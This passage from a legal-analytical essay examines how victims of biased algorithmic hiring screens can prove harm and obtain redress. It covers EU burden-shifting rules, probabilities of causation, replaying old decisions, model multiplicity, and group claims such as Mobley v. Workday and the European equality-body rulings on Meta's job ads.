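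Even so, none of these systems is harder to examine than a group of human recruiters, provided that somebody keeps the old models and records what the reviewers did. Kim and Eisler are less convincing when they argue that the main remaining obstacle is that much algorithmic discrimination never comes to light, and that standing, trade secrecy and uncertainty about vendors' liability are secondary. That may be true of most cases, but Opiotennione knew which companies had excluded people of her age and still lost. The law also affects who gets information, since a court that dismisses a case early never orders the company to disclose its data.

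### Europe's shift in the burden of proof

European courts dealt with opaque decisions long before employers used machine learning. In the 1980s the Danish manufacturer Danfoss gave staff in the same pay grade individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training, but employees could not tell how it had calculated them. Their union collected figures for 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85% more than the women on average. In 1989 the European Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

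EU equality directives now apply a broader version of this rule. A claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. American disparate-impact law also shifts the burden to the employer, but normally only after the claimant has proved a disparity with statistics. A European court can presume discrimination from other kinds of evidence.

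The rule helps less when a claimant has no facts to begin with. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer in Germany, applied twice for the same job at Speech Design. The company turned her down both times without an interview, and did not dispute that her expertise matched the advert. She asked to see the file of whoever had got the job. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to see it, or even to know whether the company had hired anyone. But the court added that a national court could count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination.

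If the shop chain operated in the EU and refused to say anything about its screen, its silence could therefore count against it. The national court would decide how much weight to give that silence, and German courts eventually rejected Meister's claim. A chain that sent every applicant a short, uninformative explanation might avoid the inference.

The case of Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, shows how the shift works with software. During the pandemic she took exams at home, and the university used the program Proctorio to watch for cheating. The program repeatedly failed to detect her face, so she kept a lamp shining on it throughout her exams. In 2022 she complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that gives non-binding rulings on discrimination.

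Pocornie had no access to Proctorio's code or to other students' results. She relied on her own experience and on published research showing that face detection often works less well on darker skin. In December 2022 the Institute decided that this was enough for a presumption of discrimination, and gave the university ten weeks to prove otherwise. The university bore this burden because it had deployed the software, even though another company had built it. An American court would probably have wanted figures showing that Proctorio itself failed more often for Black students.

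The university then produced an analysis of data from the exams. In October 2023 the Institute accepted that the evidence rebutted the presumption and ruled that the university had not discriminated against Pocornie by using the software. However, it found that the university had discriminated by not handling her complaint with enough care. Shifting the burden of proof got Pocornie an investigation that she could never have carried out herself, but it also meant that the university she was accusing supplied the evidence that decided the main question.

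### Two liability directives

A claimant like Pocornie can use equality law against the organisation that treated her badly, but often not against the vendor. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that would have made such claims easier, and gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered either the vendor or the deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

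The proposal would also have helped with causation. Suppose the law required a vendor to check its training data for bias, and the vendor failed to. The applicant would have had to show that the vendor had failed to check, that this had probably influenced her score, and that the score had led to her loss. The court would then have presumed that the failure had caused the score, unless the vendor proved otherwise. She would still have needed a national law that gave her a claim for that kind of loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

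The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. It also lets courts order disclosure and presume a defect in some circumstances. These rules would help someone suing a vendor, but the directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. According to its preamble, discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. A rejected applicant might be able to claim for a medically recognised psychological illness caused by the rejection, but not for the lost job or wages.

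## Why a proven group disparity does not show who was harmed

A claimant may get past all these obstacles and prove that a screen disadvantages her group. She may still be unable to show that she would have got an interview without the bias, because an unbiased screen would have rejected some members of the group too.

Suppose a fair screen would reject 500 of 1,000 applicants from a protected group, but a biased one rejects 600. The difference of 100 is the number of excess rejections. If the biased screen rejects 500 of 1,000 similar applicants outside the group, the gap between the groups is about 4.5 standard deviations, far more than chance would explain. A court could therefore be almost certain that the screen's bias had deprived some applicants of interviews, yet not know which ones.

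### The chance that bias made the difference

We first assume that the bias never helped anyone in the group. Then the 600 rejected applicants include all 500 whom a fair screen would reject, and the other 100 were rejected only because of the bias. If all we know about an applicant is that she is one of the 600, the chance that the bias kept her from getting an interview is 100 in 600, or 16.7%. This is called the probability of causation, the chance that a given person's bad outcome would not have happened without the bias.

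The rejection rates give the same figure. If RR is the biased screen's rejection rate divided by the fair screen's, the probability of causation is (RR − 1)/RR. Here RR is 60% divided by 50%, or 1.2, so the probability is 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%.

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, which means a probability above 50%. The formula gives a probability that high only if RR is above 2, meaning the biased screen rejects more than twice as many people as a fair one would. That is impossible in this example, because even rejecting all 1,000 applicants would make RR exactly 2 and the probability exactly 50%. Where a fair process would reject most people, an employer could exclude an entire group, and no member could prove a personal loss from these figures alone.

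The same standard can also favour claimants. Suppose a fair lender would refuse 200 of 1,000 applicants and a biased one refuses 500. The chance that bias caused any given refusal is 300 in 500, or 60%, so all 500 could win even though only 300 of them would have received a loan from the fair lender. With the hiring screen, all 600 would lose even though 100 of them would have been interviewed without the bias. Formula relief, which shares a calculated total loss among the group, avoids charging the company too much or too little, but it pays people whom the bias did not affect.

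### Why the true chance could be much higher

The assumption that bias never helps anyone in the disadvantaged group is reasonable for a simple flaw, such as one that takes three points off every woman's score, but less reasonable for most machine-learning models. A screen that marks applicants down for long commutes may disadvantage women on average but favour women who live next to the shop, some of whom may pass only because of the commute penalty.

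If that happens, the bias has denied more than 100 people an interview. Suppose the biased screen passed 50 applicants whom a fair screen would have rejected. It then rejected only 450 of the 500 people a fair screen would have rejected, so its other 150 rejections were people a fair screen would have passed. The chance that any given rejected applicant was one of them rises to 25% (150 of 600). The 100 excess rejections are the number of people the bias harmed minus the number it helped.

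Without the assumption that bias helps nobody, the rejection rates determine only a range for the share of people rejected by the biased screen who would have passed the fair one. Tian and Pearl (2013) calculated the limits of this range in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000. The lower limit is the biased screen's rejection rate minus the fair screen's, divided by the biased screen's rejection rate, or zero if the difference is negative. Here it is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6, or 16.7%. The upper limit is the biased screen's rejection rate or the fair screen's pass rate, whichever is smaller, divided by the biased screen's rejection rate. Here it is 0.5/0.6, or 83.3%. The table shows what would have to be true at each limit.

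| Applicants | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both screens reject | 500 | 100 |
| Only the biased screen rejects | 100 | 500 |
| Only the fair screen rejects | 0 | 400 |
| Both screens pass | 400 | 0 |
| Chance that bias made the difference | 16.7% | 83.3% |

The upper limit is unrealistic, because the biased screen would have to reject everyone a fair screen would pass. But the chance exceeds 50% once the bias has helped more than 200 applicants, which is conceivable if the screen measures almost nothing relevant to the job.

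Courts have often required RR to exceed 2, particularly in toxic-exposure cases. Under Tian and Pearl's result, (RR − 1)/RR is only a lower limit, so an RR above 2 is enough to show that the bias probably made the difference, but an RR below 2 does not rule that out. Tian and Pearl therefore call the courts' practice conservative.

Even this range depends on an estimate. Nobody observes how a fair screen would have treated these 1,000 people, so an expert usually estimates it from another group's results. This requires exogeneity, which means that the two groups do not differ in other ways that affect rejection. If applicants from the protected group had less relevant experience on average, a fair screen might have rejected 550 of them. That would leave 50 excess rejections and a lower limit of 8.3%, so a company that has lost on liability still has good reason to argue about this number.

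### Narrowing the range

A rejected applicant is also more than one of 600 identical cases. Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, showed that dividing people by characteristics such as experience, and calculating the range for each part, can narrow it without further assumptions about how the bias works. Suppose half the applicants have done similar work before:

| | Experienced | Inexperienced | All |
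|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Fair screen rejects | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Biased screen rejects | 130 | 470 | 600 |
| Chance that bias made the difference | 61.5–100% | 4.3–10.6% | 16.7–30% |

A rejected applicant with experience could now show that she would probably have got an interview without the bias, which nobody could show from the figures for the whole group. An inexperienced applicant would almost certainly fail to show the same. The method needs a reliable estimate of the fair rejection rate for each part of the group, and small parts will often have too few people to provide one.

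Narrowing the limits on probabilities of causation takes more information, because better mathematics will not narrow them much with the same data. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, already prove the best possible limits for decisions with any number of outcomes, such as rejection, a waiting list or an interview. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses knowledge of part of the causal structure, so evidence that an input affects the score in only one direction might help.

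A second kind of data about the same population can help much more. Tian and Pearl give an invented example of a lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 people assigned to take the drug die, compared with 14 of 1,000 assigned to go without it. From these numbers, the formula gives a 12.5% chance that the drug caused a given death among the people who took it. Outside the experiment, two of the 1,000 people who choose the drug die, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who avoid it. The experiment implies that if none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, 28 would have died. The people who avoided it already account for all 28, so the two who took it and died would have lived without it. Combining the two sets of data raises the chance from 12.5% to 100%.

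### A rule that identified its own victims

The EEOC did not need this arithmetic in its case against iTutorGroup. The company hired people to teach English online to students in China, and its software allegedly rejected applicants above fixed age limits. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, a woman over 55 applied with her real date of birth and was automatically rejected. She applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. This showed her how the system treated the same person at two ages. The woman who scored 69 has no second result to compare with hers.

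An explicit cut-off also makes it possible to list the other victims, since anyone with the application records can identify applicants above the age limits. The EEOC alleged that in early 2020 the company had turned away more than 200 other qualified applicants in the United States because of their age. Under the *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023), the company paid $365,000 and had to give the EEOC contact details for possible claimants, and the agency decided who was eligible. The company denied discriminating and disputed that its tutors were employees. It had stopped hiring in the United States, but if it resumed, it would have to invite the rejected applicants to reapply and interview those who did.

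Even this list identifies only who lost a fair chance at a job, not who would have been hired. The woman who changed her date of birth got an interview, but she might not have got an offer. The two sides had planned to gather evidence about the rejected candidates only after dealing with whether tutors were employees, and they settled before gathering it.

Her test would probably not work on the shop chain's screen, which does not take sex as an input. If the woman who scored 69 reapplied as a man with the same history, she would score 69 again.

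### Running old applications again

An investigator with the company's records can go further and replay past decisions by running the stored applications through a corrected system and listing the people who would have passed. If the shop chain's screen took three points off every woman's score, the corrected system adds them back. The woman who scored 69 gets 72 and passes, as do women who scored 67 or 68, and nobody else's result changes. Nobody can replay a recruiter's decisions, so replay is among the best reasons to think that algorithms make redress easier.

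Replay requires the original inputs, the exact version of the model that scored them, and agreement on the correction. American transplant hospitals have tried something close to this nationwide. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, using a formula that until recently gave Black patients a higher result. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the increase was between 8% and 21%, depending on the version of the formula. Patients not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. With an increase of 16%, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9 and did not qualify.

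From January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to review their waiting lists. If a Black patient's records showed a past estimate of kidney function that was above 20 but would have been 20 or below without the adjustment for race, the patient's waiting time was changed to start from the date of that estimate.

The conditions were unusually favourable because the formula was public and had few inputs, and experts had agreed on the correction. Yet at the Chicago hospital that Obayemi and colleagues studied, only 109 of 274 potentially eligible patients got waiting time back, with an average gain of 2.7 years. Another 104 got none because the hospital could not find the old test results it needed. Of the rest, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died.

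Nationally, more than 21,000 patients gained waiting time, typically 1.7 years, according to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*. Researchers there and at two other hospitals found that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. But hospitals reviewed only the patients on their waiting lists, so the policy could not help people who had died before the review or whose doctors had never referred them because the estimate looked healthy.

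A hiring vendor could store applications more reliably than hospitals stored blood tests. Pymetrics, for example, could rerun past applicants through hundreds of its models. But a vendor would also have to keep its old models, and if it relies on another company's language model, the old version may no longer be available. Vendors also have little reason to preserve evidence that could help people sue them.

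### Equally good corrections name different people

Agreeing on the correction may be even harder than getting records. An age limit can be deleted, but the bias in a machine-learning model rarely sits in a separate part that someone can remove. The vendor has to train a replacement, and because of model multiplicity, many replacements may be equally accurate and fair. This helps a claimant who has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but makes it harder to say whom a fair system would have passed.

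In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) tested whether different methods of correcting bias change the results of the same people. On each of five public datasets, they trained one model for accuracy alone, then used several methods to produce fairer versions that were about as accurate and fair as one another. They listed the people whose result each method changed. The people on every list always made up less than 9% of those on at least one, and less than 2% on a credit dataset when the methods aimed for equal acceptance rates.

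Suppose two corrected versions of the biased screen each pass 100 of the 600 rejected applicants. With an overlap just under 9%, 16 people would be on both lists and 168 on only one. Two methods would probably overlap more than this, because Krco and colleagues counted only the people on every list, a number that can only shrink as methods are added. Their lists also include people who lost out from a correction, such as men who no longer passed.

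Repeating a single method can change the list too. In ten runs on a standard dataset about incomes, one method changed the results of 18.9% of people on average, but only 0.06% of people had their result changed in every run. Another method, with no randomness, changed the results of the same 11.2% each time. A court could choose that kind of method to get a stable list, but the list would still depend on which method it chose.

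An investigator could instead run the old applications through 100 equally good models and count how often each person passes. Someone who passes 90 times seems to have a better claim than someone who passes ten times. But Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Allocation Multiplicity* that such a collection of models can be unrepresentative. If the available data make some qualified people look risky, every good model may reject them. They would fail all 100 times, even though the bias in the data may have harmed them most.

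### More qualified people than places

Rerunning applications through a screen also doesn't show who would have been hired. Jain and colleagues point out that an employer with ten openings and 25 qualified applicants can choose among them in over 3.2 million ways. All of these choices are equally good if the employer cares only about hiring qualified people.

The assumption that bias never helps anyone in the group can also fail when places are limited. Suppose 500 people from outside the group also pass the screen in the example, and the employer picks 20 people at random from everyone who passes. With a fair screen, 1,000 people pass and each has a 2% chance of a job. The bias takes that chance from 100 members of the group, who together lose two jobs on average. Now only 900 people pass, so the 400 group members among them each have a 2.2% chance and together gain about 0.9 of a job. The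 group as a whole loses only about 1.1 jobs, because its members who pass have fewer competitors.

A case about hiring at Chicago's fire department shows how a court can handle this. It concerned a written test, but the city used a cut-off score much as a screen does. About 26,000 people took the test in 1995. The city considered only those who scored at least 89 and, according to Courthouse News, chose among them at random. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* records that in 2005 a judge found the cut-off discriminatory. About 6,000 Black applicants had scored between 65 and 88. The court ordered the city to hire 132 of them, then reduced the number to 111 because part of the claim was filed too late.

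Fewer than one in 50 of these applicants could therefore get a job, and nobody could say which of them the city would have hired in the 1990s. Better records would not have helped, because the alternative was a random draw from everyone who scored 65 or more, and that draw never took place. ABC7 Chicago's *Fire dept. begins giving exams after settlement* (2011) reported that the city eventually invited nearly 1,000 of the candidates to start the hiring process, and that the jobs were for the first 111 to pass the physical, medical and background checks. The city also had to pay $30 million, which Courthouse News describes as damages for the loss of a chance.

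The transplant network avoided the problem by restoring the waiting-list time that patients had demonstrably lost because of the formula, so it did not have to work out who would have received a kidney.

### Losing an outcome and facing an unfair process

These calculations are all meant to identify people who lost something they would otherwise have had. On another view, a biased process wrongs everyone who has to go through it, whatever the result. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, draw on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as unjust treatment. They imagine a job seeker whom one company's algorithm rejects because of a protected trait. She happily takes a job elsewhere and would have refused an offer from the first company. The first company has wronged her but not necessarily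 harmed her.

If this is right, the 100 rejected applicants who would have passed a fair screen have a complaint, and so do the 500 who would have failed it and the 400 who passed the actual screen. None of them has to show how likely it is that the bias changed their result.

The argument is most convincing when the system treats every member of a group worse, as a three-point deduction does. It is weaker when the bias works through commuting time, because a woman who lives next to the shop lost no points and may even have gained from the flaw. Diberardino and colleagues say that the health-care software that used cost as a measure of need also wronged the white patients who benefited from it. They accept that this wrong was abstract and that the patients did not feel it. If they are right, being wronged is not enough to decide who should be compensated.

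The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Back pay replaces a lost outcome, so the right amount depends on who would have got the job. A company can repair its screen, reassess everyone or pay each applicant the same small amount without anyone identifying the 100. A federal court might not award damages to applicants who passed, since they may have no concrete injury, but a settlement can be more flexible. The iTutorGroup decree treated half of each payment as back pay and half as compensatory damages, although nobody had established which applicants the company would have hired.

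## Joint claims and complaints without a named victim

A woman who cannot prove that bias cost her an interview may still be able to help prove that a screen disadvantages women. One good reason to do so with others is cost. Daniel Wilf-Townsend's *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, gives the example of a $100,000 claim, which is worth bringing if the case costs $30,000 but not if it costs $200,000. A case might cost that much once experts have to test a model and lawyers have to fight the vendor for its records. If the 650 women whom the shop chain's screen rejected shared a $200,000 bill, each would pay about $308.

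Joint claimants would also share most of their evidence. The pass rates, the model and any studies linking scores to good work are the same for every claimant, so a court can examine them once. Some losses, such as a slightly lower credit limit, are too small for anyone to sue over alone but add up to a large sum across thousands of customers.

### What American courts require

In an American class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If they seek damages, the result binds every member of the class who does not opt out. A federal judge must first certify the class. The judge checks that it has too many members for separate lawsuits to be practical, and that the named claimants have typical cases and will protect the other members' interests. The claims must also share a question that the court can answer for everyone at once. In a damages case, the shared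 questions must outweigh the individual ones.

The women who sued Walmart could not show that they shared such a question. Women held about 70% of the hourly jobs in its stores but only 33% of the management jobs. The claimants presented statistics on pay and promotion and about 120 personal accounts. A sociologist also testified that Walmart's culture left it open to gender bias, but he could not say whether stereotypes had influenced 0.5% or 95% of its decisions. Five of the nine justices held in *Dukes* that the women needed some "glue" to connect the reasons for millions of separate decisions, because a court could not otherwise say why each woman had lost out. The statistics did not provide that connection, since a few stores might account for the pay gap across a whole region. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* recounts that the court also rejected a plan to work out back pay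 from a sample of cases, which it called "Trial by Formula".

The majority said that a biased testing procedure, for example, could have connected the claims, but Walmart had no test or other companywide method of evaluation. An employer that puts every application through the same screening process uses such a method.

### When automation makes claims easier or harder to join

Wilf-Townsend argues that automation helps joint claims when one program replaces many people who used to decide separately. Landlords once set rents from their own records and by phoning competitors. Many now use RealPage's software, and tenants have sued as a group, alleging that it lets landlords fix prices. RealPage and the landlords reply that the software only makes recommendations, which each landlord is free to ignore. Employers and vendors can make the same argument about a hiring score, so a court may have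 to find out how closely users follow the software before it can treat their decisions as one practice.

Automation can also make a uniform process more varied. Wilf-Townsend imagines an investment firm that replaces written product summaries with a chatbot. Every customer has a different conversation, and developers add some randomness to language models, so two customers with the same finances may get different advice. Similarly, if a chatbot chose each interview question based on the last answer, applicants would find it harder to bring a joint claim than if they had all filled in the same form. But Wilf-Townsend warns against exaggerating this effect. Human advisers and interviewers also treat people differently, so personalisation creates a new obstacle only where a company used to treat everyone alike.

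The law can make joint claims easier too. If a vendor is liable for how it designed a system, the court can examine one set of design decisions instead of how each of hundreds of employers used the system. Legislators can also ban a practice regardless of its outcome. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant claims that the pharmacy chain's video interview software assessed honesty, which would make it a lie detector test that Massachusetts employers may not require. If the claim is right, everyone who took the interview has a case, including people who did well.

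Some harms can be proved only for a group. In one of Wilf-Townsend's scenarios, a video platform's software rejects Black creators' videos about 20% more often than similar videos by others. Each creator's claim might fail on its own because the probability that bias caused the rejection is too low, but a joint claim could rest on the harm to the whole group.

In another scenario, a company unlawfully trains a language model on the work of many obscure authors. Removing one author's book would make no difference to the model, but removing all the authors' books would make it unsellable. No author can show that the company profited from their book, and American courts generally do not let a class win if none of its members has a valid claim.

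### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday is the main test of whether applicants can sue a hiring vendor together. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person read the application. BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also argue that software could infer his race from his CV, which lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

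Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021 and sued in February 2023. He sued Workday instead of the employers, so he had to argue that a law about employers applied to a software company. His lawyers argued that Title VII treats an employer's agent as an employer, and that Workday's customers had handed it the job of rejecting applicants. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted this as a possible basis for the case. Her order said that, on the facts Mobley alleged, the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and was not "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" (quoted by the law firm Fennemore in *A New Storm for Employers May Be Forming in the California Sunshine*). She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue.

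The EEOC supported the agent theory at the time. Seyfarth doubts that most employers would say they delegate rejections to Workday, and Workday says its customers make all the decisions. If the evidence supports Workday on this point, the joint claim could fail, and applicants would have to sue hundreds of employers separately.

In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed jointly. By then, four more people over 40 had joined Mobley. They said they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and employers had rejected them almost every time without an interview, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. Federal age discrimination law allows a collective action, which, unlike a class action, covers only people who sign up. Its members must be in a similar situation.

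Workday argued that the applicants were not alike, because employers can switch its features on or off and the effects vary. Judge Lin replied that they were "alike in the central way that matters", a phrase quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). The law firm CDF Labor Law (2025) explains that they all had to compete on unequal footing because of the same system, which avoids the question of who would have got each job. However, the judge applied a standard "loosely akin to plausibility", according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, and her order decided only that other applicants should hear about the case and have a chance to join.

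The size of the collective made it difficult to notify its members. Workday objected that it might include hundreds of millions of people, but the judge did not accept that the scale of any discrimination was a reason not to tell them. In July 2025 she extended the collective to people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and ordered the company to list the customers that had turned on its AI features. An applicant may remember applying through a Workday page but cannot tell whether the employer was using those features.

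More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit. They are probably a tiny share of those eligible, but we can't calculate the exact figure. BIN 1340 reports that, according to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 alone. That total includes applications from younger people, repeat applications from the same person, and applications to employers that did not use the disputed features.

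On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin ruled that California's anti-discrimination law can cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that Workday's software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it. Workday denies all the allegations and says its software considers only job qualifications.

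In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked the judge to certify nationwide class actions over alleged discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. These would matter more than the collective for people who do not know that software assessed them, because members of a class do not have to sign up.

### One practice or hundreds

Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. The proposed classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. The plaintiffs challenge three features: one compares a CV with a job advert, one measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on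 different data, and that each customer configures them for itself.

Walmart won with essentially this argument. It has some force, since the pymetrics study found that bias could be present in one position's model and absent from another's. But a vendor's common design can connect the claims if the plaintiffs show that the design causes a disparity wherever customers use it. The judge could also certify smaller classes, such as one for each feature.

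Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence about whether the features are biased, because employers made only about 27 million offers through Workday in 2024, or fewer than eight for every 100 applications. Most applicants would report rejection or silence from both kinds of employer even if one of the features were badly biased. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at each kind of employer.

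Suing together gave the plaintiffs access to Workday's records, but they may still be unable to make that comparison. According to Workday, the data it handed over contains no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of people who joined the collective. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

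### Discrimination with no identifiable victim

Under EU law, a court can find discrimination even if nobody comes forward as a victim. In 2005 a director of Feryn, a Belgian company that installed garage doors, said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued. A Brussels court dismissed the case because nobody had shown that Feryn had turned down an applicant for this reason. But the Court of Justice held in 2008 that such a statement is itself direct discrimination, since it is likely to discourage people from applying. If a claim required a rejected applicant, employers could make themselves harder to sue by deterring the people they did not want to hire.

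The court also ruled that penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive even when there is nobody to compensate. It suggested that a judge could make the employer pay to publicise the finding, order it to stop the practice, or award damages to the body that brought the case. In a 2013 case about a Romanian football club, the court added that a purely symbolic penalty is not enough.

The court went further in *Associazione Avvocatura per i diritti LGBTI* in 2020. An Italian lawyer had said on the radio that he would never employ a gay person in his firm, though he was not recruiting and had no plans to. An association of lawyers that defends LGBTI people sued, and an Italian court ordered him to pay it €10,000 and publish part of the ruling in a national newspaper. The Court of Justice held that EU law covers such a statement if its link to the firm's hiring is more than hypothetical.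 It also held that a country may let an association claim damages even if it cannot identify a victim, though EU law does not require countries to do so.

In these cases the employers had announced their prejudice, which a company with a biased screen is unlikely to do. But Italian unions have used the same approach against an algorithm. Hakkarainen (2021), in *Naming something collective does not make it so*, describes how the food delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders by reliability and participation and offered the best shifts to the highest ranked. The system ignored riders' reasons for not working, so a rider who was ill or on strike could lose rank just like one who had not bothered to turn up. In December 2020 a Bologna court found the system discriminatory and ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000. The unions did not have to find a rider who had lost a particular shift.

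In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France applied similar reasoning to job adverts on Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness had bought adverts for real vacancies without choosing to target men or women. Facebook showed adverts for mechanics mostly to men, and adverts for jobs such as receptionist mostly to women. In February, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on a complaint from the women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann. It found that Meta's algorithm discriminated by sex and that Meta should have monitored and corrected the algorithm. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October, after complaints by two women's organisations and Global Witness, and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Meta disagreed with the French decision.

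Neither body had to establish which women would otherwise have seen a job advert for a mechanic, the kind of question that helped defeat Opiotennione's case in the United States. But the complaints did not lead to compensation, and neither decision is legally binding. The complaints also relied on an unusual source of evidence, since anyone can buy an advert on Facebook and receive a breakdown of its audience by sex, while hiring vendors offer outsiders nothing similar.

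### Groups that fall between two European laws

Victims who want money through a European group claim have two main routes outside equality law. The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets organisations approved by a national government sue on behalf of consumers. These organisations can seek compensation, and can also seek an order to stop an unlawful practice without asking any consumer first. Each country chooses whether its residents must opt in to a compensation claim or are included unless they opt out, but people who live elsewhere must always opt in. The directive covers breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act, among other laws.

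Article 80 of the GDPR lets people whose data an organisation has misused authorise a non-profit body to act for them. Countries may also let such bodies act without authorisation, but not to claim compensation.

A post on the blog Transformative Private Law explains why both routes can fail people whom a model has grouped together. The directive protects consumers, so it excludes workers assessed by software, students ranked for admission and benefit claimants flagged for fraud. The GDPR protects identifiable people, so it does not cover a vendor's use of anonymous data to build a category such as "high-risk applicant". It applies once the vendor uses the category to score a particular person, but that person has to find out about the score and authorise someone to claim.

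Wachter gives the example of people who scroll slowly. The directive does not help a job applicant marked down for this, because the applicant is not a consumer. A borrower is a consumer, so an organisation could sue on behalf of slow-scrolling borrowers if the lender had broken one of the laws that the directive covers. But a court that awards compensation needs at least a description of who should receive it. Only the lender's records could show who qualifies, because borrowers do not know how fast the lender thinks they scroll. The AI Act repeatedly mentions risks to "groups of persons" but does not create a group claim of its own.

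The limits may be looser in practice. The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, is seeking damages from the software companies Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of about 10 million internet users whose data the companies allegedly used for targeted advertising. Dutch law includes all of these users unless they opt out, and in 2024 an Amsterdam appeals court allowed the case to proceed, accepting "likes" on a web page as evidence of public support. But internet users in the Netherlands can tell that they belong to this group, unlike people whom a lender has labelled as slow scrollers.

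### Speaking for people who did not ask

Hakkarainen argues that protection against algorithmic discrimination has to be collective because algorithms work by sorting people into groups. The groups keep changing and may not match any category in law, yet court procedure relies on a person recognising discrimination and acting on it. She therefore wants more protection before anyone suffers harm. Affected communities would have a say in a system's design, companies would assess its risks, and public authorities would monitor it, with the power to intervene and a closer link to the courts. She does not think companies' own assessments would be enough, since they depend on each company interpreting the law and foreseeing the dangers correctly.

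Her proposal is a sketch, and she accepts that protection cannot be entirely collective, because it would then neglect the individuals the law exists to serve. Critics of class actions have a related worry. Mullenix, in *Aggregate Litigation and the Death of Democratic Dispute Resolution*, describes the legal scholar Martin Redish's argument that courts and litigants have turned a procedure for combining claims into an undemocratic way of changing the law itself.

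The worry is most serious when a case decides people's own claims. In the earlier example of a biased screen, rejected applicants with experience had much stronger individual claims than those without. A settlement that paid everyone the same would give the experienced applicants less than they might have won alone, and it would bind any who had not heard about the case in time to opt out. Notifying applicants only partly protects them, because those who do not know whether software scored them cannot judge what they are giving up.

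A complaint like the one against Feryn leaves any victim free to sue later, but it can still create conflicts of interest within a group. If Meta showed adverts for receptionists equally to men and women, fewer women might see them, and those who missed them might include some who wanted the job. Bureau Clara Wichmann did not need those women's permission to complain.

But requiring permission would often mean that nobody complained, because few people report discrimination even when they notice it. The case for letting an organisation act without permission is therefore strong when it wants to stop a practice, and weaker when it wants to settle other people's claims for money. Such actions also help only people who have an organisation willing to bring them. People who scroll slowly have no such organisation, so they would have to rely on a public authority to notice the problem.

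## How compensation is shared when victims cannot be identified

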